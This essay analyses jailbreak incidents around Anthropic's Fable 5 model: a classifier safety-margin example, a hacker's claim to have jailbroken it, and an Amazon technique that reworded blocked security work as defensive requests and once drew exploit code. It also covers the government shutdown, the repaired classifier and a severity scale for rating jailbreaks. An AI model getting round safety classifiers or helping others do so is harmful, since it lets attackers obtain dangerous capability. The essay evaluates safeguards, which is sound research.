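Suppose a classifier rates how dangerous requests are from 0 to 100, and harmful ones score above 70. If the classifier blocks everything above 70, a disguise that lowers a request's score by five points lets some harmful requests through. If it blocks everything above 40, the same disguise lets through only requests that scored between 40 and 45, which are mostly harmless. This invented example shows how a margin below the harmful range can limit the damage from an unreported jailbreak, including one that an early tester has kept secret.

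After the launch, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should block. The list includes clearly harmful work, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that defenders sometimes need, such as developing exploits. The margin is largely lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other widely available tools can already find. Anthropic would prefer to allow much of this work but blocks a large share of it as a precaution.

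Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards sent requests to the older model in fewer than 5% of sessions. The safeguards affected some users more than the average user. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18%, but *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that its score fell to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

The margin also makes jailbreak claims harder to judge. Someone who gets a blocked request answered has beaten the classifier, even if the answer is harmless. Outsiders may reasonably call this a jailbreak, while the developer may say the safeguards worked.

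### Public claims in launch week

Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the hacker claimed to have obtained useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, and posted screenshots in support.

Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It accepted that the hacker had got the model to continue after it refused, but said the hacker had not defeated the classifiers, which run separately from the model. It also said that a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had bypassed the classifiers to get dangerous content.

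Both sides could be right under their own definitions of a jailbreak. Getting a model past its refusals defeats one layer of the safeguards, but an attacker gains little if the other layers block the dangerous material. Unlike outsiders, Anthropic could presumably check its records to see which model had produced each answer, but it also had a strong commercial interest in denying a jailbreak so soon after launch.

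### The Amazon report and the shutdown

The Amazon researchers made a separate discovery, which the company promptly reported to Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). On 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

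The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. Late that afternoon it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards for trusted partners. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including some Anthropic employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

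Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's bug bounties, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on code with known flaws and on new code with flaws planted in it. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review. The researchers then got useful results through an ordinary defensive request and several manual steps. Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders need this kind of help every day.

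On 12 June Anthropic said the technique had identified a few minor, known flaws. On 30 June it added that, in one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's published list of what the classifiers should block includes exploit development, so calling the whole episode routine defensive work seems a little generous.

Anthropic's strongest evidence is a comparison with other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration, so the technique gave attackers nothing new on those examples.

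The comparison doesn't fully settle how dangerous the technique was, because the researchers used known and planted flaws. To find out whether the technique exposed Fable 5's unusual abilities, testers would need to try it on flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but it has not published such a test.

### Whether the finders had early access

The published accounts do not establish whether the Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 or its safeguards before 9 June. Herrera and Nolan describe them as testing the newly released model, which suggests they used the public version. Kahn (2026) writes in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic. Fortune (2026) adds that the White House might have asked for the tests.

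Amazon had early access to Mythos Preview, a closely related model, because it had been a partner in Project Glasswing since April. Some of its staff could have learned what a model of this class could do. But that would have taught them little about Fable 5's classifiers, and there is no report that the same people worked on both models.

Pliny or anyone else could have practised before launch by joining the public bounty, which let participants attack very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. SecurityWeek does not report whether Pliny took part. People could also prepare without early access, since Hall found that at least 11 old jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day.

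Early access probably made little difference to the Amazon finding. The researchers didn't need an elaborate attack, and a new user might have made a similar request within an hour of launch, so two days was ample time. The episode therefore provides no confirmed example of someone using early access to prepare an attack, but it doesn't rule out that someone did.

It is also unclear why thousands of hours of testing had not prevented the problem. Anthropic had asked testers mainly to complete offensive tasks, while the Amazon technique involved defensive work near the edge of what the classifiers blocked. ALICE had already noticed inconsistent blocking of borderline requests. The testers may have found the weak area without finding this technique, or Anthropic may have known of similar behaviour and considered it too minor to fix, in which case early access could not have removed the weakness.

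### The dispute over the risk

The government reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by fixing the flaw or pausing access, but had been overconfident.

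Caution was reasonable because UK AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak, and officials could not know within a day whether the reported technique would lead to something worse. But a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the launch several times and met no objection. The government then took a drastic step over a finding that it had not publicly shown to be serious. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to defend important software.

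Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. The two sides had fallen out over military use of its models, and Anthropic had widened access to Mythos beyond a list the administration had approved. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The controls may therefore have resulted more from that wider conflict than from the severity of one jailbreak.

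Anthropic had an equally clear interest, since it was losing sales of its best model and preparing to list its shares. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate the problem. Amazon's report therefore deserves some weight, but the problem it describes could still be minor.

Moussouris said that Anthropic was not paying her (The Atlantic, quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, and her company sells help with managing software flaws. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. They knew the defensive value of such models well, but Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not yet read the Amazon report. Their letter is therefore good evidence of how the shutdown hurt defenders, but weaker evidence about the technique.

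Other outside observers were less certain that the safeguards had held. Schneier on Security described the restriction on cyberattacks as bypassed. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the national security think tank CNAS, described the incident's exact severity as contested. It proposed a standing government process to reproduce reported jailbreaks and test them on models from several companies. Such a process might have resolved much of the June dispute before anyone had to withdraw a model.

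### The return on 1 July

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that answers in the remaining cases may contain some information but too little to help an attacker.

Even with a 99% block rate, a persistent attacker could occasionally get an answer. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of working, 100 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. The attacker would also set off about 99 blocks, which should make the account easy to notice. Like OpenAI's 0% result for GPT-5.6, the 99% figure applies to a known attack and is weak evidence about new ones.

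Anthropic admitted that the repaired classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it published no figure for the increase. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that this had happened, while attackers could still use other capable models. She was probably right that the fix weakened the model for defenders, but nobody can judge by how much without Anthropic's figure.

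US CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That would be a striking judgement, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, but Anthropic is the only public source for it.

Anthropic also promised the government more early access. Before broadly releasing a model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, it will let designated agencies test the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them. This should reduce the chance that officials first hear of a weakness from another company after launch. But the US government had already helped test Fable 5, and that had not produced agreement on which flaws would justify withdrawing a model.

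### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

To deal with that disagreement, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informative) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer adds up scores on four measures: capability gain (how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools), breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability.

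The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak receives level 0. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

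The Amazon technique would probably also receive level 0, since weaker models could produce the same results. Rating findings this way is a sensible guard against panic over harmless ones. But Anthropic helped write the scale just after a dispute in which it had made the same argument, and its conclusion depends on whether the examples used to compare the models were hard enough.

Discoverability is the measure that matters most for early access, because confidential methods score zero on it and public ones get the maximum. Suppose discoverability is worth up to four points and a jailbreak scores a combined seven on the other three measures. Its total is seven if an early tester reports it privately, and eleven if the tester posts it online on launch day, where thousands of people can use it.

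The measure has a weakness, because attackers can rediscover a method that a tester keeps confidential. Anthropic also gives full marks to a method so easy to find that it might as well be public. An easy method that a trusted tester keeps quiet could therefore be scored as either confidential or effectively public, and the Amazon technique may well have been one. Reviewers should give such a method a high score, because attackers could find it without the tester's help. The scale also can't score a jailbreak that a dishonest tester keeps secret, since the developer doesn't know it exists.

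CNAS had proposed four measures a few days earlier. One, diffusion, is how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak, which covers rediscovery more clearly. Another, depth, is whether a jailbreak produces one answer, a longer conversation or a series of actions. Depth is useful for results like UK AISI's on Fable 5, where single answers came much sooner than long tasks.

### Fable 5's safeguards since July

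On 4 July, soon after the model was restored, Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) reported a security researcher's claim to have jailbroken it, but described the story as a series of online rumours. This is too little evidence to show that the new classifier had failed.

Anthropic gradually narrowed some of its restrictions. In August, it reported that an update had cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. For the update, it had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 still did not answer professional questions in areas such as virology and toxicology. Starting with a very broad block had let Anthropic release the model weeks or months earlier and refine the classifier while people used the model for other work.

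Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic chose a wider cyber safety margin because the new model was more capable, but said that the model's classifiers wrongly blocked fewer requests than Fable 5's had at launch. Anthropic also began letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Similar work had led to the June shutdown, so Anthropic evidently still considered such searches more useful to defenders than to attackers.

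Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1. This does not rule out jailbreaks at the lower levels of Anthropic's scale, including high severity.
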